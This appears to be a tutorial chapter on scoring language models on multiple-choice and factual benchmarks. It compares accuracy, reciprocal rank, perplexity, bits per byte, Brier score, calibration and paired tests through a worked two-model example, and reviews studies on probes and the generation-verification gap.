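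A table of results is easier to interpret if every model is scored the same way. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of regional knowledge, graded written answers for all its models because several commercial ones did not provide log-probabilities. The models could reason first and had to put the letter of their final answer inside a marked field. The paper acknowledges that the score then partly measures how well a model follows instructions, but regards this ability as a minimal requirement for a modern model. If the likelihood scores of open models are also of interest, they can go in a separate column left blank for the closed models.

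## What accuracy, reciprocal rank and perplexity measure

Even when every model goes through the same procedure, the evaluator still has to reduce the option scores to one number per model, usually accuracy, reciprocal rank or perplexity. The choice can change which of two models looks better, and sometimes whether they appear to differ at all.

The question about clean plates is a small example of this. The table gives the raw probabilities from the first version of the example, where the gold answer is the single token "cupboard", and the probabilities rescaled to sum to one over the five options.

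| Answer | A, raw | A, rescaled | B, raw | B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dishwasher | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| cupboard (gold) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| table | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| sink | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| oven | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

### Accuracy

Let $s_{i,c}$ be the score of option $c$ on question $i$, and $y_i$ the gold answer. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the gold answer has the highest score:

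$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_c s_{i,c} = y_i\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is one if the statement in brackets is true and zero if it is false. Both models rank "dishwasher" first, so both score 0. If Model B's probability for "cupboard" rose from 0.02 to 0.29, it would still score 0, but at 0.31 it would score 1.

Across a thousand questions these jumps partly even out, and 75% correct is easy to understand, so accuracy makes a good headline figure. But it doesn't measure how narrowly a model was right or wrong, so it doesn't rise when a model gives the correct answers more probability but still ranks the top distractor above them.

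### Reciprocal rank and Hits@k

Reciprocal rank gives partial credit for coming close. The evaluator orders the options by score and finds the position of the gold answer:

$$\text{rank}_i = 1 + \left|\{c : s_{i,c} > s_{i,y_i}\}\right|$$

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_i} \qquad \text{Hits@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{rank}_i \le k]$$

"Cupboard" ranks second in model A and fourth in model B, so the reciprocal ranks are 1/2 and 1/4. Hits@1, which is the same as accuracy, is 0 for both. Hits@3 is 1 for A and 0 for B, and Hits@4 is 1 for both, so whether Hits@$k$ distinguishes the models depends on $k$.

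A mean reciprocal rank (MRR) looks better than it is if the reader forgets the chance level. Under random guessing, the gold answer is equally likely to land in each of the five places:

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \frac14 + \frac15\right) \approx 0.457$$

An MRR of 0.50 on CommonsenseQA is therefore barely better than guessing. For Hits@k the chance level is simply $k/5$.

Reciprocal rank gives the most weight to places near the top. Moving the gold answer from second to first adds 0.5 to the score, while moving it from fifth to fourth adds only 0.05. *What Can Secondary Predictions Tell Us?* (Kamfonas and Alon, 2022) traces the measure to TREC-8, a 1999 evaluation of systems that answered questions with a list of results. The weighting makes sense there because a correct result is far more useful to the user at the top of the list than further down. In a multiple-choice test,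 nobody reads down the ranked options, so the weighting is only a convention.

Very different models can have the same mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Suppose each question has five options. A model that ranks the gold answer first on half of the questions and last on the other half has an MRR of 0.6, and so does a model that ranks it first on 20% and second on 80%. Their accuracies are 50% and 20%. For strong models, MRR adds little to accuracy. At 90% accuracy, for example, it must lie between 0.92 and 0.95.

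A rank also doesn't show how far apart the probabilities are. Kamfonas and Alon studied questions about a passage, some of which had no answer in the text. On one question, the model gave "no answer" a probability of 0.990 and a correct answer, its second choice, 0.005. They count this as a near miss because the correct answer ranked second, although its probability was nearly 200 times smaller than that of the first choice. Model A's "cupboard" also ranks second, but it has two thirds of the probability of "dishwasher".

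Averaging ranks only over the questions a model got wrong creates another problem. Kamfonas and Alon did this with a type of median and expected better models to have lower (better) medians, but the medians often weren't lower. They attribute this to near misses becoming correct answers as training continues and dropping out of the calculation, which leaves the questions where the correct answer ranks far down. The MRR avoids this because it covers all the questions.

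### Ties

The formula for rank counts only the options that score strictly higher, so a gold answer that shares a score with others gets the best place it could have. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction Methods* (2020) calls this the optimistic rank. The pessimistic rank puts the gold answer last among its equals, and the realistic rank is the mean of the two:

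$$\text{rank}^{-}_i = \left|\{c : s_{i,c} \ge s_{i,y_i}\}\right| \qquad \text{rank}^{\text{real}}_i = \tfrac12\left(\text{rank}^{+}_i + \text{rank}^{-}_i\right)$$

Here $\text{rank}^{+}$ is the optimistic rank. If a model gives all five options the same score, its reciprocal rank is 1 under the optimistic rule, 0.2 under the pessimistic one and 0.33 under the realistic one. The optimistic rule therefore gives a perfect score to a model that doesn't distinguish between the options.

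Exact ties are unusual among log-likelihoods but common among coarse scores. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) had models rate each option separately on a scale from 0 to 100. On 26.7% of 1,140 MMLU questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its top rating to more than one option. The gold answer had the top rating to itself on 47.0% of the questions and shared it on 21.2%, so the model's accuracy could range from 47.0% to 68.2%, depending on how the evaluator breaks ties. The paper reports 55.9%.

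When options tie, EleutherAI's evaluation harness picks the first one. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show the effect on a model that gives every token the same probability. With letter scoring, it gets 22.95% on MMLU instead of the 25% expected from guessing, because the first option is correct in 22.95% of the questions.

### Rank among the options and rank in the vocabulary

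The ranks so far compare the gold answer with only four distractors. An evaluator can also rank it among all the tokens in the vocabulary, which is a much harder test and can give a different rank. In model A, "cupboard" stays second, because no answer outside the list gets a probability above 0.09. Model B gives unlisted answers a total probability of 0.52, so up to 25 of them could each have more than the 0.02 it gives "cupboard". The rank of "cupboard" in the vocabulary could therefore be anywhere from fourth to 29th, and its reciprocal rank from 0.25 down to 0.03.

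Tests of factual knowledge often use this ranking. The best known, LAMA (Petroni et al., 2019), turns facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checks whether the model predicts the missing word. In *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021) used the same kind of test to check whether BERT, a model that fills in hidden words, predicted adjectives that people had listed as typical of 509 nouns. With the best sentence pattern, "most balloons are ___", the larger BERT had at least one listed adjective among its ten most probable words for 56.4% of the nouns.

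The gold answers in such a test are ranked against other good answers. For "mittens are generally ___", people had listed "knitted" and "colourful", while BERT predicted colors and words such as "thick" and "short". Those are sensible descriptions, but they lower the rank of the gold words.

A word can rank high for reasons unrelated to the fact being tested. Apidianaki and Garí Soler hid the first word of sentences such as "___ bananas are healthy" and looked up the rank BERT gave to "all". The MRR of "all" was 0.220 for properties that people consider true of all or most members of the class, and 0.221 for properties that hold only for some. The similar scores suggest that "all" is a common way to start such a sentence, although either score alone might look like evidence that BERT has learned which properties apply to the class.

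### Log loss and perplexity

Log loss and perplexity use the probability itself. The log loss on a question is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the gold answer, and perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_i -\log P(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_i m_i}\right)$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of tokens in the gold answer to question $i$. "Cupboard" is one token, so the raw log loss is 1.61 for model A and 3.91 for model B, and the perplexities are 5 and 50. A perplexity of 50 means the gold answer was as probable as one of 50 equally likely tokens. Model A's perplexity equals the number of options only by coincidence.

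An evaluator can also compute perplexity from the rescaled probabilities. *Whom to Query for What* (2026) does this and warns that the result differs from the usual token-level perplexity. For the plates question, the rescaled log loss is 1.19 for model A and 3.18 for model B, and the perplexities are 3.3 and 24. This version depends on the number of options. A model that divides its probability evenly among the five options gets a perplexity of exactly 5, so model B does far worse than an even split. A table labeled only "perplexity" could contain either version.

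Average perplexity also depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose a model gives the gold answer a probability of 0.20 on one question and 0.02 on another. The perplexities are 5 and 50, and their mean is 27.5. The formula instead averages the log losses and then takes the exponential, which gives 15.8. This is the square root of 250, because the probability of both answers together is 0.004, or 1 in 250. Averaging the perplexities directly gives more weight to the questions on which the model did worst.

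Raw perplexity can change while the model's choice stays the same. Suppose further training doubles the probability that model B gives to every option, to 0.60, 0.04, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.02. The perplexity of the gold answer falls from 50 to 25, a large improvement by the usual standards. But the training has only made the model more likely to produce one of the listed words. The gold answer is still fourth, the accuracy is still 0, and the rescaled probability is still 0.04.

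Schaeffer and Koyejo give a formula that separates the two kinds of improvement. For options with a single wording each, it reads

$$-\log P(\text{gold}) = \underbrace{-\log P(\text{any listed option})}_{\text{format}} \; \underbrace{-\log P(\text{gold} \mid \text{any listed option})}_{\text{decision}}$$

The decision term is the rescaled log loss. Model A's loss of 1.61 is the sum of 0.42 for the format and 1.19 for the decision, and model B's loss of 3.91 is the sum of 0.73 and 3.18. Most of the gap between them therefore comes from how they choose among the options. Doubling model B's probabilities reduces its format term to 0.04 and does not change its decision term. If the gold answer has several wordings, the loss has a third term for the exact wording in the dataset.

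### Choosing the option with the lowest perplexity

Researchers also use perplexity to choose an answer. They compute it for each option, pick the option with the lowest value, and report accuracy. When perplexity is computed over only the option's tokens, this picks the same option as the highest average log-probability per token, because perplexity is the exponential of the negative of that average. This perplexity is used to choose an answer, so it isn't comparable with the perplexity of the gold answer, which is used to score the model.

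Whitehouse, Weyde and Madhyastha (2023), in *Towards a Unified Model for Generating Answers and Explanations in Visual Question Answering*, answered multiple-choice questions about images by picking the option with the lowest perplexity. Their model's accuracy was 74.6% with this method, compared with 65.7% when it wrote an answer and they picked the option with the most similar word representation. As in the comparisons of written answers and probabilities, some of that nine-point difference comes from matching good written answers to the wrong options.

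*F-Eval* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scored commonsense questions by the probability of the whole text, including the question. Including the question doesn't affect a comparison of summed log-probabilities, because it adds the same amount to every option, but it can change which option has the lowest perplexity, since perplexity depends on the average per token. Suppose the question has eight tokens with a total log-probability of -24, the correct answer "dishwasher" adds one token with -1.2, and the wrong answer "under the bed" adds three tokens with -5.4. Over the options alone, "dishwasher" has the lower perplexity, 3.3 against 6.0. Over the whole text, its perplexity is 16.4 and that of "under the bed" is 14.5, because "under the bed" has three tokens that are more probable than the question's average token, while "dishwasher" has only one.

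Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of the method in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*. They took 88,910 questions from ten datasets, including CommonsenseQA, and had a language model rewrite every option as a statement. For each of 95 models, they counted the statement with the lowest perplexity as the answer. Accuracy under this method improved only slowly with model size, and instruction training made little difference to it. When the same models saw the options and wrote their choice, accuracy rose steeply with size. Small models often did better with the statements, while large ones did much better when they wrote their choice.

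With few exceptions, the first and second choices had almost the same perplexity. Bondielli and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' preferences are diffuse, but the similarity is partly a result of the arithmetic. If two twelve-token statements differ in one word, and one word is ten times as probable as the other, the perplexities differ by only 21%, provided the remaining words are equally probable in both. A model can therefore strongly prefer one word even when the sentence perplexities are close.

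### A 2022 alternative to perplexity

Peng, Li and Zhao (2022) proposed an alternative to perplexity in *Evaluate Confidence Instead of Perplexity for Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning*. They objected that perplexity favors common words and suffers from surface form competition, in which a statement scores worse because the same idea could be worded differently, even though that doesn't make the statement less true.

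Non-Replacement Confidence uses ELECTRA, a model trained to detect which words in a sentence another model has replaced. ELECTRA judges each word separately, so it can accept either of two synonyms as original. The evaluator puts each option into a sentence with the question and averages ELECTRA's confidence that the words are original. This method reached 51.8% accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Scoring by perplexity reached at most 45.7% with a model of the same size, and 42.2% with GPT-2 XL, a larger model.

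The comparison changes the model along with the metric, so the gain may come from ELECTRA's training and not from the score. The gain was also small next to the gain from scale, since the largest GPT-3 had already reached 66.7% a year earlier with PMI, which corrects for an option's general probability. The proposal is now dated because today's chatbots predict the next token and have no detector for swapped words. The paper also uses "PPL" for a formula that omits the exponential. This doesn't affect which option is chosen, but it would make model A's perplexity 1.61 instead of 5.

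### Different tokenizers and bits per byte

Perplexity depends on the tokenizer, as the per-token average does. If another model gives "cupboard" the same probability as model A but splits it into two tokens, that model's perplexity is 2.2 instead of 5.

Bits per byte repairs this by dividing the total log loss, measured in bits, by the length of the text in bytes:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\sum_i \log_2 P(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_i b_i}$$

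Here $b_i$ is the number of bytes in the gold answer. With its leading space, "cupboard" is nine bytes long, so model A scores 0.26 bits per byte and model B 0.63. Splitting the word into two tokens changes neither figure.

Schaeffer and Koyejo show that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers call it independent. They consider models that have learned nothing and give all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, so each token takes $\log_2 V$ bits. A larger vocabulary increases the bits per token but splits the text into fewer tokens, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, the total number of bits is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, so these models get different scores depending on their vocabulary size. This happens because the tokenizer has learned common strings from data, even though the model has learned nothing.

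Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Schaeffer and Koyejo scored ignorant models on the letters of MMLU's gold answers, bits per byte ranged from 4.34 to 10.00 depending on the vocabulary, while accuracy stayed the same. They also compared trained models that had the same architecture and training documents but 85 different tokenizers. The correlation between a model's bits per byte on a benchmark and its score there was -0.30 for math word problems and 0.02 for a grammar test, where -1 would be perfect agreement. In another 49 trained models, most of the differences in bits per byte on four multiple-choice benchmarks came from the format term, which doesn't affect accuracy.

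For models that differ in their training data, bits per byte has done better than the usual metrics, which are mostly accuracy. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested which metric lets a developer choose training data from cheap experiments. It used 25 existing models with 150 million parameters and 25 with one billion, trained on different texts within each size. For every pair of training texts, it checked whether the text that produced the better small model also produced the better large one. On a 30-benchmark average, this was true for 77.0% of pairs with the usual metrics and 83.7% with bits per byte.

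They attribute the gain to a better ratio of signal (the spread between models) to noise (the variation between the last few checkpoints of one model), which rose from 10.0 to 31.5. The advantage was greatest on tasks that small models can't do at all, such as writing programs, where nearly every accuracy is close to zero. On HellaSwag the share of correct pairs rose from 74.3% to 95.3%, but on PIQA it fell slightly. Results on CommonsenseQA were poor even with bits per byte. In a similar test with 60-million-parameter models, only 65.8% of its pairs were correct, compared with 94.5% for ARC-Challenge and 50% expected by chance.

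### The probability on the wrong options

Neither raw nor rescaled log loss depends on how a model divides the remaining probability among the distractors. The Brier score does. It adds up the squared errors of the rescaled probabilities over all the options:

$$\text{Brier}_i = \sum_{c} \left(p_{i,c} - \mathbb{1}[c = y_i]\right)^2$$

The Brier score is 0 for a model that gives the gold answer a probability of 1, and 2 for one that gives a single distractor a probability of 1. Dividing the probability evenly over five options gives 0.80. Model A scores 0.72, slightly better than an even split, and model B scores 1.36. If model A kept 0.30 on "cupboard" but spread the other 0.70 evenly over the distractors, its score would improve to 0.61, and "cupboard" would become its first choice. Its rescaled log loss would be 1.19 with either distribution.

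Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that accuracy is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities of the distractors as well as that of the correct answer. With five options, a rescaled probability above 0.5 for the correct answer guarantees that the model is right, and one below 0.2 guarantees that it is wrong. In between, as with Model A's 0.30, the model is right only if no distractor has a higher probability.

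One study measured how closely scores on individual benchmark questions followed training compute, using five families of models whose compute could be estimated. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the raw log-likelihood of the correct answer. Only about 40% did when the probability was rescaled over the answer options. The Brier score was about as hard to predict as the rescaled probability, and accuracy was harder. The probabilities of the correct answer and the wrong options usually rose together as models grew, but for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. A forecast of accuracy therefore has to account for the wrong options as well as the correct answer.

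A score can follow compute closely because it includes everything the model learns about how answers look, such as the format term above. Following compute closely therefore doesn't make the raw log-likelihood the better measure of ability.

### Calibration

Log loss and the Brier score, unlike accuracy, are strictly proper, which means that a model gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. Suppose that, for a certain kind of two-option question, the first option is correct 60% of the time. A model that gives the first option a probability of 0.6 has an expected log loss of 0.67, and one that gives it 0.9 has an expected log loss of 0.98, but both have the same accuracy because both choose the first option.

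Calibration measures this honesty separately. The model's confidence on a question is the rescaled probability of its first choice. The evaluator sorts the questions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

This is the expected calibration error, where $n_b$ is the number of questions in bin $b$. Suppose a model is 90% confident on 60 questions and gets 48 right (80%), and is 50% confident on 40 questions and gets 24 right (60%). It is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, and its calibration error is 0.10. Comparing only its average confidence (74%) with its overall accuracy (72%) would make it look almost perfectly calibrated.

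Calibration can't be judged from a single question, such as the plates question. It also doesn't show what a model knows, because a model that always gives each of five options a probability of 0.20 is perfectly calibrated if its choices are right 20% of the time. Calibration should therefore be reported with accuracy, as it was in the comparison of decision models.

### Questions with more than one right answer

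All of these formulas treat the gold answer as the only correct one. Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024), in *Every Answer Matters*, object that commonsense questions usually have several good answers, some more common than others. They collected 100 answers from people to each of 101 questions about everyday scenes, such as what tool someone uses to put cheese on a pizza, and grouped answers with the same meaning. They then grouped a model's written answers in the same way and compared the two distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

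$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{c} P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

$P$ is the distribution of people's answers and $Q$ is the model's. If everyone gave the same answer, the score would equal the log loss. Suppose 80 of 100 people keep clean plates in the cupboard and 20 leave them in the dishwasher. With the rescaled probabilities as $Q$, model A scores 0.61 and model B scores 2.14. These are lower than their log losses of 1.19 and 3.18 because "dishwasher" now counts as partly correct. Collecting 100 answers for every question is expensive, and CommonsenseQA has only one label per question.

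### Comparing two models on the same questions

A difference between two averages may be luck, so an evaluator needs to know how large the luck could be. The two models answer the same questions, and many questions are easy or hard for both. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by working with the difference on each question, $d_i$:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } d_i}{\sqrt{N}}$$

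Suppose two models answer the 1,221 validation questions of CommonsenseQA with these invented results:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 850 | 75 |
| First model wrong | 46 | 250 |

The first model scores 75.8% and the second 73.4%, a difference of 2.4 points. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the difference has a standard error of 1.8 points and could easily be chance. If the evaluator pairs the two models' results, the standard error falls to 0.9 points, and the difference is 2.6 times its standard error.

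McNemar's test gives the same result using only the 121 questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. If the models were equally good, each would get 60.5 of these right on average, with a standard deviation of 5.5. The first model got 75 right, which is 2.6 standard deviations more. The 1,100 questions on which both models were right or both were wrong don't help show which is more accurate. The plates question would be one of these for models A and B.

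With log loss, the plates question does count, and contributes a difference of 2.30. But a few such questions can decide the average. If model B's log loss were 0.1 lower than model A's on each of nine other questions, model A would still have the lower average over all ten, by 0.14. It therefore helps to report how many questions each model did better on, as well as the average. A permutation test works for any of these metrics. It repeatedly swaps the two models' scores on randomly chosen questions and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one.

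Two models can differ clearly on one metric but not on another. Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, trained small models to write Nepali in Latin script. Llama 3.2 3B had 0.042 fewer bits per byte than Qwen2.5 3B on the reference answers, with a 95% interval of 0.039 to 0.046. The models' generated answers scored 30.5 and 30.6 for similarity to the references, and paired tests found no significant difference.

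A paired test also accounts only for chance in which questions the benchmark includes. Heineman and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by up to 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. A test on two models' final checkpoints can show that one model is better, but not that its training method is better. Pant and colleagues trained every model three times for this reason.

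### Which metric answers which question

| Question | Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gold answer come first? | Accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| How near the top is it? | Reciprocal rank | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Is it among the first three? | Hits@3 | 1 | 0 |
| How probable is it among everything the model could write? | Raw log loss (perplexity) | 1.61 (5) | 3.91 (50) |
| How probable is it among the listed options? | Rescaled log loss (perplexity) | 1.19 (3.3) | 3.18 (24) |
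| How probable is it, for models with different tokenizers? | Bits per byte | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| How good are the probabilities of all the options? | Brier score | 0.72 | 1.36 |
| Does the model's confidence match its accuracy? | Calibration error | needs many questions | needs many questions |
| Could the difference between the models be luck? | Paired test | needs many questions | needs many questions |

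## Why probabilities can show differences that generated answers hide

On the plates question, models A and B have the same accuracy but different log losses, because accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first. Greedy decoding has the same limitation, because at each step it picks the most probable token regardless of its exact probability.

### Changes that never reach the text

The probability of "cupboard" does not affect either model's text until it exceeds the 0.30 probability of "dishwasher". If further training raised it from 0.02 to 0.20 in model B and left the other listed probabilities unchanged, model B would match model A on every listed option but still write "dishwasher".

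Greedy decoding also hides changes in a word's probability once that word is the most likely. If "cupboard" ranks first, the model writes it whether its probability is 0.35 or 0.99. Like accuracy, the written answer can therefore stay the same when a probability changes tenfold and flip when it changes by two percentage points.

### What sampling can recover

Sampling at a temperature of 1 recovers some of the lost information. Model A then writes "cupboard" in about one reply out of five, and model B in about one out of fifty. A single reply from each rarely shows this difference, because 78% of the time neither model writes "cupboard". With 50 replies from each, model A writes it about ten times and model B about once, a gap of about three standard deviations. Reading the two probabilities directly takes only one run of each model.

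The number of replies needed from each model for a gap of three standard deviations is

$$n = \frac{9\,\left[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two probabilities. For 0.20 and 0.02 this gives 50. For 0.002 and 0.0002 it gives about 6,100, although model A's probability is still ten times model B's.

Longer answers are harder to find by sampling. Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, point out that seeing a particular text once takes about $1/P$ samples, where $P$ is its probability, and that $P$ usually shrinks exponentially with length. If each token of a twelve-token answer has a probability of 0.3, the answer turns up about once in 1.9 million replies. They define explicit knowledge as what an evaluator can quickly and reliably get from a model by sampling, and implicit knowledge as what any algorithm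 can extract from its probabilities within a fixed computing budget. Sampling is one such algorithm, so implicit knowledge includes explicit knowledge.

Sampling shows differences between models more easily on a whole benchmark than on a single question. Suppose all 1,221 validation questions of CommonsenseQA were like the plates question. With one sampled reply per question, model A would get about 244 right and model B about 24, which is enough to tell them apart without repeated samples. The accuracy of sampled replies estimates the average probability of a correct answer, but it can't identify the questions on which the models differ. Greedy decoding would give a repeatable score but hide the difference completely.

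### Facts that a model ranks correctly but rarely writes

If a model can give the right answer a fair probability without writing it, a count of correct written answers is an incomplete measure of what it knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by ranking instead. They collect right and wrong answers to a question, score each with some method $S$, and compute the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

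$$K_q = \frac{1}{\text{number of pairs}} \sum_{(a,\,\tilde a)} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here $a$ is a right answer to the question $q$ and $\tilde a$ is a wrong one. If the score is the raw probability, "cupboard" scores higher than three of the four distractors in model A and one of the four in model B, so $K$ is 0.75 for model A and 0.25 for model B.

Gekhman and colleagues applied the definition to three instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the gold answer if the model had not produced it, and had another language model mark every answer right or wrong.

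They compared three kinds of score. The simplest is the probability the model gives the answer after the question, with or without a correction for length. For the second, they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and read the probability of the token "True". The third comes from a probe, a simple classifier that they trained to predict whether an answer is right. Its input is the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the question and the answer.

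The probe ranked the answers best in all 12 combinations of model and topic. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best probability-based score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 8B to 57% higher for Gemma 2 9B. The probability of "True" always did better than the probability of the answer itself.

One question is which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The gold answer, "Volvo Buses", had a probability near zero and never appeared in 1,000 samples. The two correct and four wrong candidates form eight correct-wrong pairs. The answer probabilities ranked three of these pairs correctly, the "True" probabilities ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

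On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. Yet on 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the gold answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it. The researchers also used each score to pick one answer per question. These are the average accuracies of the three models, in percent:

| How the answer was picked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2 |
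| Highest answer probability among the samples | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score among the samples | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the gold answer added | 32.0 |
| A perfect choice among the samples | 44.3 |

The row with the gold answer added suggests how much the models could gain from generating better candidates, though this method isn't usable in practice because it requires the answer in advance. Choosing the most probable sample improved on greedy decoding by only 1.1 points.

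These results support the idea that models encode facts they don't generate, but they also show a limit of likelihood scoring. A gold answer that never appears in 1,000 samples nearly always has a very low probability, so cloze scoring would also have missed the facts that only the probe detected. A low probability is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. The probe also had the advantage of being trained on about 2,000 other questions. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of that training, but the probe may still have learned something about what right answers to such questions look like.

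### Recognizing a fact before producing it

The gap between judging an answer and producing it is often called the generation-verification gap. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tracked it during training. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten differently worded sentences per fact. As training went on, they asked each model either to supply the answer or to judge a proposed answer, which was sometimes wrong. The models could reason first, and another language model graded their replies, so both tests used generated text.

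Every model learned to verify the facts before it could generate them. The gap between the two abilities opened and, in most models, closed again, but the training loss fell steadily throughout and did not reflect it. Davidson and colleagues then continued the training on unrelated facts. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined slowly and levelled off well above it. The log loss on the original sentences rose as generation failed, but it did not show that verification had survived. In this experiment, likelihood tracked what the models could generate more closely than what they could verify.

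They also replaced the answers to some facts with new ones. The models soon wrote only the new answer but accepted both answers when asked to verify each one. A score that compares just one of these answers with unrelated distractors would miss the contradiction.

Large commercial models show a similar gap on facts that few texts mention. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time. It accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two friends disagree about a score and one is right, a model with these rates that judges both claims independently would accept only the correct one in 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 2.4%.

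The gap between 50% and 80% or 88% is less simple than it looks. A model that guesses gets half of the yes-or-no judgments right but almost never produces an exact basketball score. A model can also reject a wrong score from partial knowledge, such as who won. The difficulty of a judgment also depends on which wrong answer the model is shown. Davidson and colleagues note that "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

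### True statements against false ones

*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) uses likelihood to test a model on facts without asking it a question. Its benchmark, FACTOR, gives the model a passage from Wikipedia, a news article or an expert's answer, and four possible next sentences. One is the original, and the other three are false versions that OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote by making small changes, such as replacing "became Chief Justice" with "declined the position of Chief Justice". The model passes if the true sentence has the highest average log-probability per token.

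Keeping the changes small matters because a badly written false sentence would be easy to reject. In a manual check of the Wikipedia version, 97.6% of the altered sentences were false and 94.0% were fluent. Guessing would score 25%. Among 17 models with up to 66 billion parameters, the best scored 58.0% on Wikipedia, 68.1% on news and 55.9% on the experts' answers.

On Wikipedia text, GPT-J, with six billion parameters, had a slightly better perplexity than OPT-66B (7.4 versus 7.6), but OPT-66B scored higher on FACTOR (57.7% versus 53.5%). Muhlgay and colleagues then checked which measure agreed with the text the models wrote. They gave each model the passage and the next sentence up to the point where its true and false versions start to differ, sampled three continuations for each example, and labeled 1,200 of them by hand. Among the continuations that mentioned the fact, 38.8% of OPT-66B's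 were true, compared with 24.8% of GPT-J's.

The likelihood ranking also predicted which facts a model would get right. When OPT-66B had ranked the true sentence above the false one, it wrote the true claim 46.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% on the other examples. For GPT-J, the figures were 30.0% and 10.5%. OPT-66B still wrote something false more than half the time after ranking the true sentence higher, because a true sentence can be more probable than one false sentence without being more probable than every alternative. The comparison covers only two models, which the researchers picked because their perplexities were close and their FACTOR scores were not. It is still useful evidence that comparing the probabilities of true and false statements is a better guide to a model's factual accuracy than perplexity.

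### Asking for a judgment or reading the probability

An evaluator can test whether a model has learned that archers release arrows rather than interviews by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the", or by asking it in the prompt which word is more likely to come next. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, using tasks on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. They tested three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three OpenAI models, with up to three wordings of the question for each task.

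The researchers used probabilities both for the direct comparison and for the prompts that asked the model a question about a sentence. For a question, they compared the probabilities of the possible replies, such as "1" and "2", so failures to extract an answer from generated text can't explain the results. The methods differ in whether the model has to answer a question about the sentence. The direct comparison nearly always did best. The exceptions included OpenAI's two strongest models, which did relatively well with one of the prompts on plausibility. The less a prompt resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with those of the direct comparison.

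Hu and Levy conclude that a failure under such a prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks an ability. They suggest a parallel with linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. The probabilities a model gives to sentences would correspond to its competence, and its replies to prompts would correspond to its performance.

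The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't apply to language models, because people can correct their slips given more time, but extra time doesn't help a model. On this view, a model's failures reflect its competence. Hu and Levy answer that examples in the prompt or written reasoning can correct a model's errors. Later evidence supports them, at least on reasoning. In the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, letting models reason before answering added 30 points on math word problems.

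*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* extends the argument to comparisons between models.

That 2024 paper makes the same contrast on word prediction and grammar, and argues that having to interpret a prompt hides what smaller models can do. If so, comparing a large and a small model by their answers to such prompts overstates the difference in what they have learned.

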